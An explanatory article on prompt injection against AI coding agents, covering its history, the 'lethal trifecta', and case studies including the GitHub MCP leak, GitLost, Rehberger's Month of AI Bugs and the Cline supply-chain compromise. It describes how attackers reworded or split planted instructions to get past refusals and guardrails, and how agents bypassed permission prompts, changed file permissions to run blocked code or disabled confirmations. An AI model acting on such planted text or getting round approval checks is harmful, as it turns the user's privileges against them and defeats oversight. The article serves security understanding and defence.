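# Prompt injection as a danger for autonomous coding agents

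## How text that a coding agent reads can take control of it

A coding agent is an AI system that reads and edits software and runs commands on a person's behalf. It combines a language model, which produces text, with an ordinary program that gives the model tools and carries out the actions specified in that text. Anthropic's Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex are well-known examples. Prompt injection is an attack on coding agents and most other software that passes text to a language model. An attacker places instructions in content the model will read, such as a bug report, a web page or a comment inside a file, to make the model act against its user's interests. The attacker doesn't need a password or access to the victim's computer, only the ability to write somewhere the agent will later read.

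The flaw is older than coding agents. The security firm Preamble found it in OpenAI's early model GPT-3 and reported it privately to the company on 3 May 2022, according to Preamble's *Declassifying the Responsible Disclosure of the Prompt Injection Attack Vulnerability of GPT-3*. It became widely known that September, when Riley Goodside posted examples online. The software developer and blogger Simon Willison named the attack the next day in *Prompt injection attacks against GPT-3* (2022). The early targets were more or less toys. Goodside got a translation prompt to print a joke instead of a translation, and within days strangers got a recruitment startup's Twitter bot to announce that it would overthrow the president.

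### One bug fix, step by step

Suppose a developer maintains a small program that handles dates. The project's files and a history of every change to them are stored in a public repository on the hosting site GitHub. Any GitHub user can open an issue there, which is a post that reports a bug or asks for a feature. Someone opens an issue reporting that the program crashes on 29 February, and the developer asks the agent to fix the bug in that issue.

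*Unrolling the Codex agent loop* (Bolin, 2026) describes how OpenAI's agent handles such a request. The program around the model first assembles a prompt, which is all the text the model will receive: standing instructions, a list of tools, some facts about the developer's machine and, last, the request. The model responds with either a final message or a request for a tool call. Here, it requests the text of the issue. The program fetches the issue, appends it to the prompt and sends everything back to the model, which then requests the file that handles dates. After reading the file, the model requests an edit and a test run. If a test fails, the program adds the error message to the prompt and the model tries again. Once the tests pass, the model may open a pull request (a proposal to merge changes into the project, which other people can inspect first). It then writes a closing message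 and the loop ends.

Everything the agent reads stays in the prompt, at least until the prompt grows too long and the program replaces it with a summary. Bolin notes that each new prompt begins with an exact copy of the old one, and that a single user request can set off hundreds of tool calls. Anthropic's *How Claude Code works* describes much the same cycle of gathering context, acting and checking the result, with the model choosing each step based on what the last one found. So a bug report that the developer may never have opened can steer a long chain of actions, which is useful when the report is honest.

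To fetch the issue, the agent needs a connection to GitHub. This often runs over the Model Context Protocol (MCP), an open standard for linking AI applications to outside data and tools. Anthropic's *Introducing the Model Context Protocol* presented it as a replacement for the separate connectors that developers maintained for each data source. An MCP server answers the agent's requests. GitHub's official server lets a model read public and private repositories, read issues and submit pull requests, as Willison (2025) explained in *My Lethal Trifecta talk at the Bay Area AI Security Meetup*.

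Before taking some actions, a coding agent shows a permission prompt, which asks the user to approve that one action. In Claude Code's Manual mode, these prompts appear before file edits and shell commands, which are typed instructions to the operating system. In auto mode, now the usual default, a classifier makes most of those decisions. But a user who lets the agent fetch an issue has not checked what the issue contains.

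### Why the planted text works

Suppose the person who reported the crash is an attacker, and the report has a second paragraph, below the complaint about 29 February, that tells any AI agent reading it to do something for the attacker. On the next pass through the loop, the prompt contains both the developer's request and the attacker's paragraph as text. Willison (2025) writes in *The lethal trifecta for AI agents* that "everything eventually gets glued together into a sequence of tokens," which are the word fragments, stored as numbers, that a language model takes in and puts out. Models are useful because they follow instructions in text, but they cannot reliably rank those instructions by who wrote them.

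Companies that build models use tags to divide the token stream into roles, such as the user's words and the output of a tool, and train the model to give the roles different weight. In Codex, the order of priority for the opening prompt is system, developer, user, assistant. But the tags are themselves tokens in the same stream. Software outside the model can also blur the roles. In Anthropic's toolkit for building agents, the result of a tool call travels in a message of type "UserMessage", the same type that carries whatever the user adds mid-task. This is only a naming convention and is not evidence of how the model processes the text.

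In *Prompt Injection as Role Confusion*, Ye, Cui and Hadfield-Menell (2026) trained a simple classifier to tell from a model's internal activity which role tag a passage was in. They trained it on passages of ordinary web text, each wrapped in five different tags in turn. Because the words stayed the same, the classifier could learn only the effect of the tags. Then they sampled 200 real conversations for each of four models and put the users' sentences under the tool tag, where an attacker's text would appear. The classifier still scored those sentences as 76–88% user text and never as more than 20% tool output, so how the text sounded affected the score more than its tag did.

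To test whether this internal confusion contributes to the hijacking of agents, Ye and colleagues hid a fixed command to send out a private file in web pages that an agent had to summarise, and varied only the wording around it. Over 1,000 attempts, the attack succeeded 2% of the time when the model registered the command least strongly as user text and 70% of the time when it did so most strongly. This is fairly strong evidence for the mechanism, though they probed models of 20 to 120 billion parameters and the largest commercial ones may differ.

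Models often ignore planted commands. When the same team ran 100 attacks with a plain planted command, the success rate was 0–2% for every model except the small gpt-oss-20b, where it was 26%. Ye and colleagues attribute such resistance to memory. They argue that training has taught models to resist familiar kinds of attack, but not to recognize that a request came from a web page. If they are right, a model that resists upload requests in general will also refuse some of the developer's own, and an attack with unfamiliar phrasing can still succeed.

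### The comparison with SQL injection

Willison took the name "prompt injection" from SQL injection, an older attack on databases. SQL is the language programs use to send commands to a database. A careless program builds a command by pasting a visitor's input into a template, such as a search for the record matching a username. A visitor who types SQL into the username box can then get the database to run it, deleting or copying whole tables. An app that pastes a stranger's text beneath an instruction to translate it into French combines instructions and input in the same way, a practice Willison called the "original sin" of AI engineering in a 2025 talk.

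Parameterised queries protect databases from injection. The program sends the command with a blank in it and sends the value separately, so the database treats the value as data whatever it contains. In 2022 Willison hoped for something similar in language models, with separate slots for instructions and data. Niel Thiart then pointed out that one GPT-3 model already accepted instruction and input as separate fields, and the attack worked on it anyway. Four days after naming the attack, Willison (2022) wrote in *I don’t know how to solve prompt injection* that he had "no idea how to reliably beat" it. A note from April 2023 on the original post describes the two-slot solution as extremely difficult, if not impossible, with the current architecture.

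In *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, published in December 2025, a technical director at Britain's National Cyber Security Centre who signs as David C worries that security staff hear the word "injection" and expect the kind of fix that works for SQL injection. A language model does not separate data from instructions; it only predicts the next token from the text so far. Marking untrusted passages and training the model to prefer the real instructions both help, but they impose a distinction that the underlying technology lacks. David C prefers to treat prompt injection as a confused deputy problem, in which someone tricks a program into using legitimate powers that they themselves lack. Programmers can repair a classical confused deputy, but David C argues that a language model is "inherently confusable" and that designers therefore have to limit what a successful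 attack can do.

Willison and David C disagree less than David C's title suggests. Willison's analogy holds up well for the cause, which is the mixing of trusted and untrusted text. It fails for the remedy, as Willison had noticed by 2023. It is less certain that it will always fail there, since David C writes only of "a good chance" that prompt injection will never have a proper fix.

### What does not count as prompt injection

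Prompt injection is often confused with jailbreaking. MITRE's *LLM Jailbreak*, an entry in the American research organisation's catalogue of attacks, defines jailbreaking as getting a model to override its safety behaviour and give out what it should withhold. A jailbreaker is typically the model's own user, trying to break its maker's rules, whereas the user of a coding agent is the victim of the attack. Willison (2024) objected to the confusion and proposed a strict test, recorded in maxime.sh's *Prompt Injection versus Jailbreaking Definitions*, that an attack is prompt injection only if someone has joined trusted text to untrusted text.

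Pillar Security's *The terminology problem causing security teams real risks* says that MITRE and OWASP, a body that publishes lists of common software risks, both class jailbreaking as a form of prompt injection. This makes some sense, since both work through crafted input and an attacker can plant a jailbreak in a web page. Willison insists on separating them because developers who think prompt injection means getting chatbots to hand out napalm recipes will conclude that it is an embarrassment for the vendor and doesn't concern them.

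Willison (2026), in *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code*, distinguishes between an agent that deletes the wrong files or clears a live database by accident and one that acts on instructions someone smuggled in. The same safeguard might catch either, but a low failure rate protects much less against an attacker, who adapts to the safeguard and keeps trying until something works.

Ordinary malicious code is also a separate problem. Most projects depend on packages, bundles of ready-made code that a developer downloads. A poisoned package can steal passwords as soon as it runs, whether a person or an agent installed it, and without any model misreading anything. The two problems overlap when text leads to malware. Willison imagines a package with instructions that tell the reader to fetch an extra component, which is the malware, before running the tests. This counts as prompt injection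 because the text turns the agent against its user, although a hurried human might well follow the same instruction.

A harder case came up in August 2026, when Willison (2026) reported in *Breaking Claude Code Opus 5 Auto Mode* that the security researcher Johann Rehberger had got Claude Code to run hostile code. Willison treated the attack as prompt injection, but a reader called hyperpape objected that the model had never followed a malicious instruction from the attacker's website. The agent had carried out its task in an environment that Rehberger had set up, where an ordinary-looking step caused the harm. Willison agreed, and three days after the post he relabelled the attack "more of a confused environment attack".

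The case isn't prompt injection under the definition either, since nobody planted an instruction. That is slightly uncomfortable, because hostile code still ran on the machine, as it might after a successful injection. A model that could perfectly tell its user's words from a stranger's would have been no safer. David C's confused deputy fits the case more naturally than the SQL analogy does. A real cure for prompt injection, if one is ever found, would not reduce this part of the danger.

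### Where the text gets in, and what it can reach

*SKILLSHIELD* (Wu, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) lists issues, pull requests, dependencies and documentation among the places where an outsider can plant instructions for a coding agent. On a public repository, any GitHub user can write an issue. One attack in Willison's running log, *163 posts tagged "prompt-injection"*, began in the title of an issue, which a project's automated agent read whenever someone opened a new one. Another began at the bottom of a README, the introductory file of a repository, after a user had asked an agent to review that repository. Some files can influence an agent more directly. Claude Code can read a file named CLAUDE.md or AGENTS.md as standing guidance for a project, which is useful in one's own repository but risky in a copy of a stranger's, where the stranger may have written that guidance.

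The rest arrives through tools. An agent that looks up an error message on the web reads whatever the page contains, including hidden text. Packages include documentation, and their programs print messages that the model receives as command output. Each MCP server can add another source, such as a mailbox or a shared document. Willison complains that MCP encourages people to mix tools from different makers and leaves them to work out which combinations are dangerous.

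Hijacking a chatbot without tools usually produces only a silly or offensive answer, though chatbots with access to private data can leak it, and many have. A coding agent can do more damage because it works with the privileges of the developer using it. According to Anthropic's documentation, Claude Code can run any command that the user could. Wu and colleagues note that the machines where agents work also hold credentials, the keys and passwords that a developer uses to publish software or get into a company's servers. They report that across six models, agents without added defences carried out 46–80% of malicious requests to execute code. Those tests did not isolate where an instruction came from, so they show how readily an agent runs harmful commands but give little evidence of how often planted text succeeds.

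Sandboxes and undo features also leave gaps. Codex runs its own shell tool in a sandbox, which limits what a command can touch, but the sandbox doesn't cover tools provided by MCP servers. Bolin says those tools must enforce their own limits. Claude Code can undo its edits to files, but not its changes to a remote database or a live service. To estimate the possible damage, David C suggests imagining that the attacker has direct access to every tool the agent has. On a developer's machine, those tools often provide access to private data and a way to send it out. An agent that has both and also reads untrusted content has what Willison calls the lethal trifecta.

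## The lethal trifecta and the GitHub demonstration of May 2025

Willison published the argument behind the phrase on 16 June 2025, as a warning to people who connect tools to a language model themselves. It has four premises:

1. A language model follows instructions in the content it reads, whoever wrote them.
2. An attacker can supply some of that content.
3. The agent can read private data.
4. The agent can send data to a place the attacker can read, which security researchers call exfiltration.

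The attacker can therefore steal the data. The first premise applies to language models in general. The other three describe a particular agent and make up the trifecta: exposure to untrusted content, access to private data and the ability to communicate externally.

The conclusion is only that the theft can happen, not that it will. Willison wrote that there was "a very good chance" that a model would obey a planted request. That estimate now looks too high for crude attacks, which most of the models in Ye and colleagues' tests resisted, but an attacker can keep rewording the request.

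Any tool that makes web requests satisfies the fourth premise, even one that only loads images, because the requested address can contain the stolen text. Willison listed 17 products in which researchers had reported this kind of attack since April 2023. The vendors had fixed almost all of them promptly, usually by blocking the route by which data could leave. But no vendor can block that route for a set of tools that a user has put together.

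Willison had already used the phrase three weeks earlier, on 26 May, in *GitHub MCP Exploited*, to describe an attack on GitHub's official MCP server. He had earlier worried about people combining several servers, but GitHub's server provided all three parts by itself.

### What happened in the demonstration

Marco Milanta and Luca Beurer-Kellner, of the Zurich security company Invariant Labs, had found the attack. Their *GitHub MCP Exploited* (2025), which gave Willison's post its title, describes a demonstration account with one public repository (a simple Pacman game) and several private ones containing personal projects and information about the owner. The owner had connected Claude Desktop, Anthropic's desktop app, to the account through GitHub's server.

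The researchers, playing the attacker, opened an issue on the public Pacman repository that asked for information about the game's author and the author's other projects. This issue was the untrusted content. Nothing happened until the owner asked Claude 4 Opus, then a very recent model, to look at the open issues. When the model reached the planted issue, it used the owner's credentials to read the private repositories, which was the access to private data. It then opened a pull request on the Pacman repository containing what it had found, which was the external communication. Because the pull request was public, anyone could read about the owner's private projects, salary and plan to move to South America.

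By default, Claude Desktop asks the user to confirm each tool call, so the leak also depends on a user who approves calls without looking or has chosen to always allow them. Milanta and Beurer-Kellner show that a simple attack on a well-trained model can steal the data, but they give no success rate.

### Why GitHub could not simply patch it

Invariant Labs describes the problem as architectural. Every tool was genuine and worked as intended. The owner had the right to read the private repositories and to open a pull request on the public one, so GitHub's server received properly authorised requests and had no way to detect that a stranger's text had prompted some of them. The failure occurred in the model, which GitHub did not run. Milanta and Beurer-Kellner conclude that GitHub alone cannot fix this by changing the server, and that the protection has to come from the agent system as a whole.

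They are right that no patch would cure it, but GitHub has since added a partial defense. In August 2025 it began scanning what agents send to public repositories through its hosted version of the server, and blocking calls that contain an exposed secret such as an access key. GitHub warned that this would not stop leaks of other kinds of data. The scan would probably have missed the Pacman leak, because a salary doesn't look like an access key.

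### Was the access token to blame?

Some developers thought the owner had made a basic mistake. GitHub offers fine-grained access tokens, which grant access only to the repositories a user chooses. In the Hacker News discussion where miki123211 also commented, one participant argued that a token for the Pacman repository alone would have stopped the attack. The participant added that a token for the whole account is dangerous to create at all, "let alone give to Claude".

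The objection is correct about this case. With the narrow token, the model could have fully obeyed the planted issue and found nothing private to publish. But this doesn't refute Willison, because narrowing the token is one way to remove the private data from the trifecta.

Invariant Labs also recommends giving agents as little access as possible, but it complains that token permissions are rigid and often limit what an agent can usefully do. A developer who wants help with five repositories must either keep swapping tokens or create one that covers all five, and many will presumably create the single token.

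Invariant's alternative is to limit the agent to one repository per session. A program between the agent and the server compares each call with the earlier ones and blocks any call that names a different repository. The developer can keep the broad token, and planted text cannot override the rule because the program makes a simple comparison without using the model. In the demonstration, the program would have blocked the first attempt to open a private repository.

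The rule has drawbacks too. An agent bound by it cannot repair a library and then update the program that uses it, unless the developer starts a new session in between. The rule also covers only calls to GitHub, so an agent with a separate web tool could still leak the one repository it was allowed to read. Invariant sells the product that enforces the rule, so there is reason to be a little cautious about its case against tokens.

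### A second leak, in July 2026

GitHub has since built GitHub Agentic Workflows, which runs coding agents unattended. It starts an agent when an event occurs in a repository, such as someone opening an issue, and gives the agent instructions that the project's maintainers wrote in plain English. In July 2026, several outlets reported that an attacker could trick the product into leaking private repositories.

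In *GitLost*, published by the security company Noma, Levi describes testing a workflow that started when someone assigned an issue to a person or an agent. The workflow read the issue, could post a comment in reply and had read access to the organisation's other repositories, including private ones. The planted issue was disguised as a follow-up from a sales executive. Once GitHub's automation had assigned it, the agent fetched the README files of a public and a private repository and posted both in a public comment. All the repositories belonged to Noma, according to Expert Insights' *Researchers Trick Misconfigured GitHub AI Agent Into Leaking a Private Repo* (2026).

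The attack had the same three parts as the 2025 case: the issue was the untrusted content, access to other repositories supplied the private data, and the comment carried it out. This time the attacker did not have to wait for a user to ask about the issues. The agent acted without human sign-off, as SiliconANGLE's *‘GitLost’ vulnerability let GitHub’s AI workflows leak private repositories* (2026) points out. GitHub's guardrails, which were meant to prevent such a leak, blocked the planted request when it stood alone. Levi tried variations until one extra connecting word made the model treat the request as a continuation of its existing task.

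Expert Insights blames a workflow with too many permissions and a guardrail that an attacker could get past with the right wording, which is the token objection again. This is a fair reading. GitHub's guidance recommends minimal permissions, and GitHub's *Under the hood* (March 2026) had already named public comments as a place where a hijacked agent might put stolen secrets. Noma proposed only a note in the documentation warning teams about sharing keys between repositories, which GitHub had not added when The Next Web's *‘GitLost’* appeared. But the misconfiguration was to give a public-facing agent access to private data, so the case supports Willison's argument even if the customer is at fault.

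GitHub Agentic Workflows left preview on 28 October 2026 and is now available for every repository on github.com, according to Rojas's *GitHub Agentic Workflows open source tool reaches general availability* (2026). Agents have read-only access by default, and separate jobs with limited permissions do the writing. These protections do not cover custom jobs or workflows with direct write permission, as InfoQ's *GitHub Makes Agentic Workflows Generally Available with Isolation and Budget Controls* (2026) notes, so much of the security still depends on how each team configures its workflows.

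### Removing one part

Both thefts needed all three parts. The planted issue gave the agent instructions to collect the data, private access let the agent read the data, and a public place to write let the agent send it out. Willison therefore advises removing one part completely rather than relying on filters that catch most attacks.

Removing the untrusted content means deciding whose words the agent may read. GitHub Next's *Control what your agentic workflows see with integrity filtering* describes a filter for Agentic Workflows that hides material according to who wrote it and whether a maintainer has endorsed it. At one setting the agent sees only code and pull requests that maintainers have merged, and at a looser one it also sees what owners, members and collaborators write. This is an obvious problem for an agent that sorts bug reports from strangers, because both settings hide those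 reports. A maintainer can let a report through with a label or a thumbs-up, but somebody has to read it first. When a contributor proposed a similar filter for GitHub's MCP server in 2025, DevClass' *Researchers warn of prompt injection vulnerability in GitHub MCP* called it "an interesting but crude solution" that would lose many useful contributions.

The filter does nothing about the other two parts. GitHub Next says that it "cannot prevent leaks across repos", because the system tracks where private data came from but does not yet stop it from going somewhere public.

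Developers can remove the private data by giving the agent a narrowly scoped token or running it in a sandbox with no credentials. This suits work on open-source software, but it rules out most uses of the agent at a company whose code is all private. As a compromise for credentials, Willison suggests in *30 posts tagged “lethal-trifecta”* that agents get only keys to non-production accounts with strict spending limits. An attacker may still steal those keys but can do less with them.

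Willison considers the outward channel the easiest part to restrict without making a system much less useful. His example is Lockdown Mode, an optional ChatGPT setting that OpenAI introduced for organisations in February 2026 and began extending to personal accounts in June. OpenAI's *Introducing Lockdown Mode and Elevated Risk labels in ChatGPT* (2026) explains that browsing in this mode uses only stored copies of web pages, so no live request leaves the company's network. The restriction is deterministic, meaning that ordinary software enforces it every time without relying on a model to recognise an attack. It does not prevent the injection itself, so an instruction planted in a stored page can still distort ChatGPT's answer.

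Users lose live web access, file downloads, images in responses, live connections to other services, and the Deep Research and Agent Mode features. OpenAI says most people don't need the setting. For Codex, the company makes network access optional and labels it "Elevated Risk". If a developer keeps it off, the agent can't do ordinary things like look up current documentation.

Partial restrictions on an agent's internet access have a poor record. Anthropic's Claude Cowork, an agent for office work, could by default contact only approved domains. In January 2026 the security firm PromptArmor showed that these included Anthropic's own service, so a planted instruction could make the agent upload a user's files to an attacker's account there. In July Ayush Paul found a subtler gap in the Claude chatbot, which could follow links on pages it had already opened. Paul built a site with a link for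 each letter of the alphabet, and Claude revealed the user's name by following the links that spelled it. Anthropic has since closed that gap. As both GitHub cases illustrate, a coding agent that is allowed to comment or open a pull request on a public repository can send data out even if it can reach nothing else on the internet.

### Harm without theft

The trifecta covers only data theft. An agent with no way to communicate can still delete files or corrupt a database, and one with no private data can still put a flaw into a public program. Willison (2025), in *New prompt injection papers*, calls this the concept's one problem because some of the attacks it omits are worse than theft. These attacks include what Johann Rehberger calls the AI kill chain, in which planted text leads an agent to run its tools automatically.

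Willison was responding to Meta's *Agents Rule of Two* (2025), which appeared on 31 October and adapts the trifecta to cover such attacks. Until models can reliably detect and refuse prompt injection, Meta proposes, an agent should have at most two of these properties in one session:

- A: it can process untrustworthy inputs.
- B: it can access sensitive systems or private data.
- C: it can change state or communicate externally.

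A change of state is any lasting alteration, such as overwriting a file. An agent that needs all three properties must not run autonomously, and a human or another reliable check has to approve its actions. In the Hacker News thread about the GitHub exploit, miki123211 had already proposed a limit of two, but applied to the trifecta's original parts.

In one of Meta's examples, an internal coding agent can reach and change live company systems. It has B and C, so it must give up A. A filter checks who wrote everything the agent reads, and people review material the filter wrongly blocks. Meta also allows an agent to switch which two properties it has during a session. For instance, it can browse the web first, then lose the ability to communicate before it opens internal systems. The text from the web is still in the prompt after the switch, so the agent should also lose the ability to change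 those systems.

Willison liked the rule "a lot" but soon found a problem. Meta's diagram labelled every pair of properties "safe", including A with C, but an agent that reads hostile text (A) and can change things (C) may do harm without access to private data. Mick Ayzenberg, a security researcher at Meta, replied that B covers any sensitive system. An agent without B can therefore change only things that don't matter to its user's security, for example inside a tight sandbox. Meta then replaced "safe" with "lower risk".

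With Ayzenberg's reply, the rule still holds, but applying it depends heavily on what counts as sensitive. An agent that can publish changes to a popular open-source program surely has access to a sensitive system, because everyone who installs the next version will run what the agent wrote. It therefore has all three properties, even if it holds no secrets and so seems to have only A and C. An agent on a developer's own machine, with the developer's credentials and a network connection, also has all three as soon as it reads a stranger's bug report. Under Meta's rule, neither agent should work unsupervised.

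## From planted text to running commands: the August 2025 bugs and later attacks

Rehberger's AI kill chain has three steps. First, planted text reaches the model, which is the prompt injection. The agent then becomes a confused deputy, using its user's powers for the attacker. Finally, the agent's tools run without needing anyone's approval. Willison (2025) writes in *The Summer of Johann* that the lethal trifecta inspired the name. The chain also covers harm that the trifecta leaves out, because the attacker gains the agent's power to act as well as its data.

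Rehberger worked through the chain on Devin, a coding agent from Cognition that takes tasks over Slack and then works alone. In *AI Kill Chain in Action*, a post on Rehberger's blog Embrace the Red, Devin visits a hostile web page while researching a task. Text on the page gets Devin to put its files on a small web server, open that server to the internet and send the attacker the address. The tool that opens the server is meant to let users try out a website Devin is building, and Devin can use it without asking. Devin refused at first, but it followed the instructions after Rehberger split them between two pages, which made the harmful purpose less obvious.

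The automatic link matters most because designers can break it with ordinary software. Nobody can yet make a model reliably ignore planted text, and an agent without any powers is no use for coding. But if a program outside the model blocks every risky action until the user approves it, the attacker also needs the user's approval. GitHub's Michael Stepankin came to a similar view after testing attacks on Copilot, GitHub's coding assistant. The Stack reports that he could still reliably trick even the most resistant model, Claude Sonnet 4, and thought people had to keep monitoring the agent's actions for now. An attacker will therefore look for actions that need no approval or for a way to switch approval off, and Rehberger found both.

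Bruce Schneier and co-authors use a similar name, the "promptware kill chain", for a different sequence, which has seven steps and begins with prompt injection (summarised by the Berkman Klein Center, 2026). They assume that the injection will succeed and concentrate on stopping the later steps, such as the attacker's spread to other machines.

### The Month of AI Bugs

In August 2025 Rehberger published a report almost every day in a series called the Month of AI Bugs. According to Embrace the Red's *The Month of AI Bugs* (2025), he wanted to raise awareness of security flaws in AI agents, especially coding agents, and to put some pressure on vendors that did not respond.

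Embrace the Red's *Wrap Up* lists 29 posts. Four are about Windsurf, and three each are about Devin, Google Jules, Amazon Q and Amp. Others cover OpenHands, Codex, Cursor, Claude Code, GitHub Copilot, AWS Kiro and Cline, plus a few products that aren't coding agents, such as ChatGPT. These demonstrations show that an attack is possible but are weak evidence of how often it would work.

The simplest consequence was data theft. Claude Code asked for permission before running most shell commands, but not those on a built-in list that it treated as harmless. Rehberger asked Claude to search the list for a way around the prompts, and it picked out several network-diagnostic commands. These look up internet addresses, and a lookup can carry a stolen key to the attacker's server as part of the address. Claude refused direct requests for the file of keys, according to Embrace the Red's *Claude Code*,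 so Rehberger disguised which file the planted text targeted. The public catalogue of software flaws lists this one as CVE-2025-55284, and the advisory, OSV's *GHSA-x5gv-jw7f-j6xj* (2025), attributes it to an "overly broad allowlist". A similar mistake turned up in 2026. Claude Code had pre-approved all of Hugging Face, a site where anyone can upload models, so it could fetch an attacker's pages there without a permission prompt, according to Vulners' *CVE-2026-54316 Claude Code*.

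Other attacks made the agent run the attacker's program. Rehberger paid $500 for a month of Devin and asked it to look into a GitHub issue that mentioned a support tool. Devin followed the link, downloaded the tool and tried to start it. The operating system blocked it, so Devin changed the file's permissions and tried again, which gave Rehberger remote control of Devin's machine. Embrace the Red's *I Spent $500 To Test Devin AI For Prompt Injection* adds that agents "like clicking links", and that attacks often work on the first try once the agent reaches a page the attacker controls.

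GitHub Copilot could write to files in a project without asking, including one that could hold a setting to turn off every confirmation. In Embrace the Red's *GitHub Copilot*, planted text gets Copilot to change that setting and then run whatever the attacker chooses. Reading every permission prompt carefully would not have protected a user, because the prompts stopped appearing. Two other researchers, Markus Vervier and Ari Marzuk, found the flaw independently. An assessment in the official record, MITRE's *CVE-2025-53773* (2025), rates the technical impact as "total" but lists no known exploitation. Amp and AWS Kiro had the same weakness, which Rehberger calls a common design flaw that vendors could easily catch while planning a product.

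Some planted text is invisible to people. Unicode, the standard that gives every character a number, includes characters that screens don't display but models can still read. A developer could therefore hand Google Jules an issue that looked harmless but contained hidden instructions. Rehberger (2025) states in *Agentic ProbLLMs*, a set of slides from that December, that Google had not fixed this in its Gemini models, although Rehberger first reported it in February 2024. The trick also worked several times with Copilot, but Rehberger found it unreliable there, and the model often refused.

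Adversa AI's *Windsurf Agent Security Risks* describes how an attack can also outlast the session. Windsurf keeps memories between sessions, so a hostile instruction that an attacker plants there stays active in later ones. For the last post of the month, Embrace the Red's *AgentHopper*, Rehberger built a virus. A single planted text contained separate instructions for Copilot, Amp, Amazon Q and Kiro. Once one of these agents obeyed, the program it downloaded would copy the text into the developer's other repositories, where the next developer's agent might read it. Rehberger made the virus require approval before each copy, and he published the post only after the vendors had patched all four flaws.

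### Why some flaws stayed open

Anthropic fixed the Claude Code flaw in 11 days. Amazon took 12 days to fix a flaw that let planted text run commands through Amazon Q, but issued no advisory until October. Microsoft knew about the Copilot problem before Rehberger reported it on 29 June, and fixed it on 12 August.

Cognition acknowledged the Devin reports of April 2025 but did not answer questions about fixes. Rehberger published the reports after more than 120 days, longer than the 90 or 120 days researchers commonly allow. Willison says the flaws went unfixed because fixing most of them would have made the tools dramatically less useful, and because some of these systems are "simply insecure as designed".

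Embrace the Red's *How Devin AI Can Leak Your Secrets via Multiple Means* shows that Devin could leak secrets through its shell, its browser and the images it displayed in chat. Cognition could hardly take the shell away from an agent whose job is to write and test software. Blocking internet access by default, which Rehberger recommended, would also have disrupted a lot of ordinary work. Anthropic's quick fix caused little disruption, because few users would miss being able to run network diagnostics without an approval prompt.

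But some of the fixes Rehberger proposed to Cognition also required little effort. One was to ask the user for approval outside the chat before opening Devin's machine to the internet, something that presumably happens rarely. Another was to stop the chat from loading images from unknown sites. Cognition had apparently already turned off link previews in Slack, which closed a similar leak without hurting the product much.

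The need to keep agents useful is an even weaker explanation for how Windsurf handled reports of security flaws. On 1 August 2025, the security company HiddenLayer reported a flaw that leaked data even when the user had turned off automatic execution. According to HiddenLayer's *SAI Security Advisory* (2025), it had received no response when it published on 17 October. Another firm, Tenable (2025), suggested in September that Windsurf require approval for a single tool that reads web pages, and was still asking for an update a month later. The extra prompt would annoy users, but the agent would still be useful.

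Willison explains why nobody can close every route, but not why some vendors left the easy ones open. Rehberger thinks a few vendors either don't understand prompt injection or ignore it. *Agentic ProbLLMs* (2026), the paper that came out of the project, warns of a "normalization of deviance", in which people come to accept an unsafe practice because it hasn't yet led to disaster.

### The Cline attack

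Cline is an open-source coding agent with millions of installs. Rehberger's series had covered a data leak in it, but its best-known security failure came from another agent, Claude, which the company used to sort bug reports. Claude read every new issue in Cline's repository, so anyone with a GitHub account could trigger it by opening one. The issue's title went directly into the prompt, and Claude could run shell commands.

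The sequence below combines three accounts: security researcher Adnan Khan's *Clinejection*, Cline's *Postmortem* (2026), and an outside investigation, *Raptor Finds Root Cause of Cline’s Supply-Chain Compromise*.

- **21 December 2025:** Cline adds the issue-sorting agent.
- **1 January 2026:** Khan reports privately that an instruction in an issue title could lead to the theft of Cline's publishing keys. Several further messages over the next five weeks bring nothing but a ticket number.
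- **28 January:** Someone opens an issue on Cline's repository with a title that copies Khan's test.
- **9 February:** Khan publishes the flaw. Within 30 minutes Cline removes the agent and begins replacing its keys, but it deletes the wrong token for npm, the registry that distributes its command-line tool.
- **10 February:** An anonymous person emails Khan, claiming to hold keys that still work. Khan passes this on, and Cline replies the next day that it has replaced them all.
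- **17 February:** Someone uses the surviving token to publish an unauthorised version of the command-line tool. It stays up for about eight hours.

The issue-sorting agent did not have the publishing keys. Its GitHub access was limited to reading the repository and writing on issues, so a check for private data would have found little beyond its Claude API key. But GitHub lets a project's automated jobs share a cache, a store of files that saves time on later runs. Code running in the issue-sorting job could replace files there, and the nightly release job, which did have the keys, would then load and run them. An attacker who could run commands in a job with few privileges could therefore reach one with many, a danger that the kill chain describes but a check based on the trifecta can miss.

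Khan and Cline confirm the flaw in the agent's setup and the mistake with the token. Khan also tested the first step on a copy of the repository, where Claude Opus 4.5 ran the planted instruction every time.

We can only infer how the attacker got the token, though the inference is strong. *Raptor Finds Root Cause*, which used an AI tool to search public records, treats the issue of 28 January as the confirmed way in. Khan is more cautious and calls the issue-sorting agent only the most obvious path, although Cline's nightly release jobs failed between 31 January and 3 February in a way that suggested a tampered cache, which fits the date of the issue. The attacker's identity is unknown, and AI Incident Database's *Incident 1680* still describes the exploit as having "reportedly" happened.

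The release had about 4,000 downloads, according to *Cline Supply Chain Attack Detected* (Likhith, 2026). Its only change from the previous version was an added line that installed OpenClaw, a legitimate open-source AI agent. Cline reported no evidence that anyone's data had leaked, but the addition was still risky. Likhith points out that OpenClaw runs permanently in the background with broad access to the machine, and that versions from before late January had a critical flaw. The release was set to install the newest version, which presumably had the fix.

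Cline's precautions explain only part of this luck. It had replaced the keys for its editor extension, which has far more users than the command-line tool. The monitoring company StepSecurity flagged the release within 14 minutes because someone had published it by hand rather than through Cline's usual automated process, but Cline didn't release a clean version until the evening. Until then, the attacker could have shipped almost anything. Willison (2026), in *Clinejection*, is thankful that the attacker "did not take any more dangerous steps than that".

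Cline's setup was careless, but larger companies had related problems. In August 2026, researchers from Novee showed at the Black Hat security conference that a single hostile issue could compromise agents from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI in those companies' own repositories, with default settings (Underhill, 2026, *Black Hat 2026*). The attacks on Claude Code and Gemini CLI could steal credentials, while the one on Codex left lasting instructions in an AGENTS.md file. All three companies have since released mitigations.

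### How much hostile text is on GitHub

These cases show what an attacker can do but not how many people are trying. Nakibly and Babo (2026), in *Who Is Prompt-Injecting Coding Agents?*, published the first large count of attempts in November. They collected all of the roughly 95 million public issues and pull requests that users created on GitHub from June to September 2026, and added about 48 million items, including comments, from an archive going back to August 2025. They then searched for HTML comments, notes in a page's source that GitHub doesn't display but an agent usually receives.

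About 4.9 million items had hidden text, nearly all of it innocent. Two language models picked out passages that seemed to address an AI, a program removed text that came from projects' own templates, and people checked the remaining 5,251 items by hand. They found 2,281 that were aimed at AI agents. In two thirds of these, projects were coordinating their own agents. Others told a reviewing agent which language to write in, or asked contributors' agents to leave parts of a form to humans. Attacks made up 43 of the 2,281, or about one in every 3.3 million items searched.

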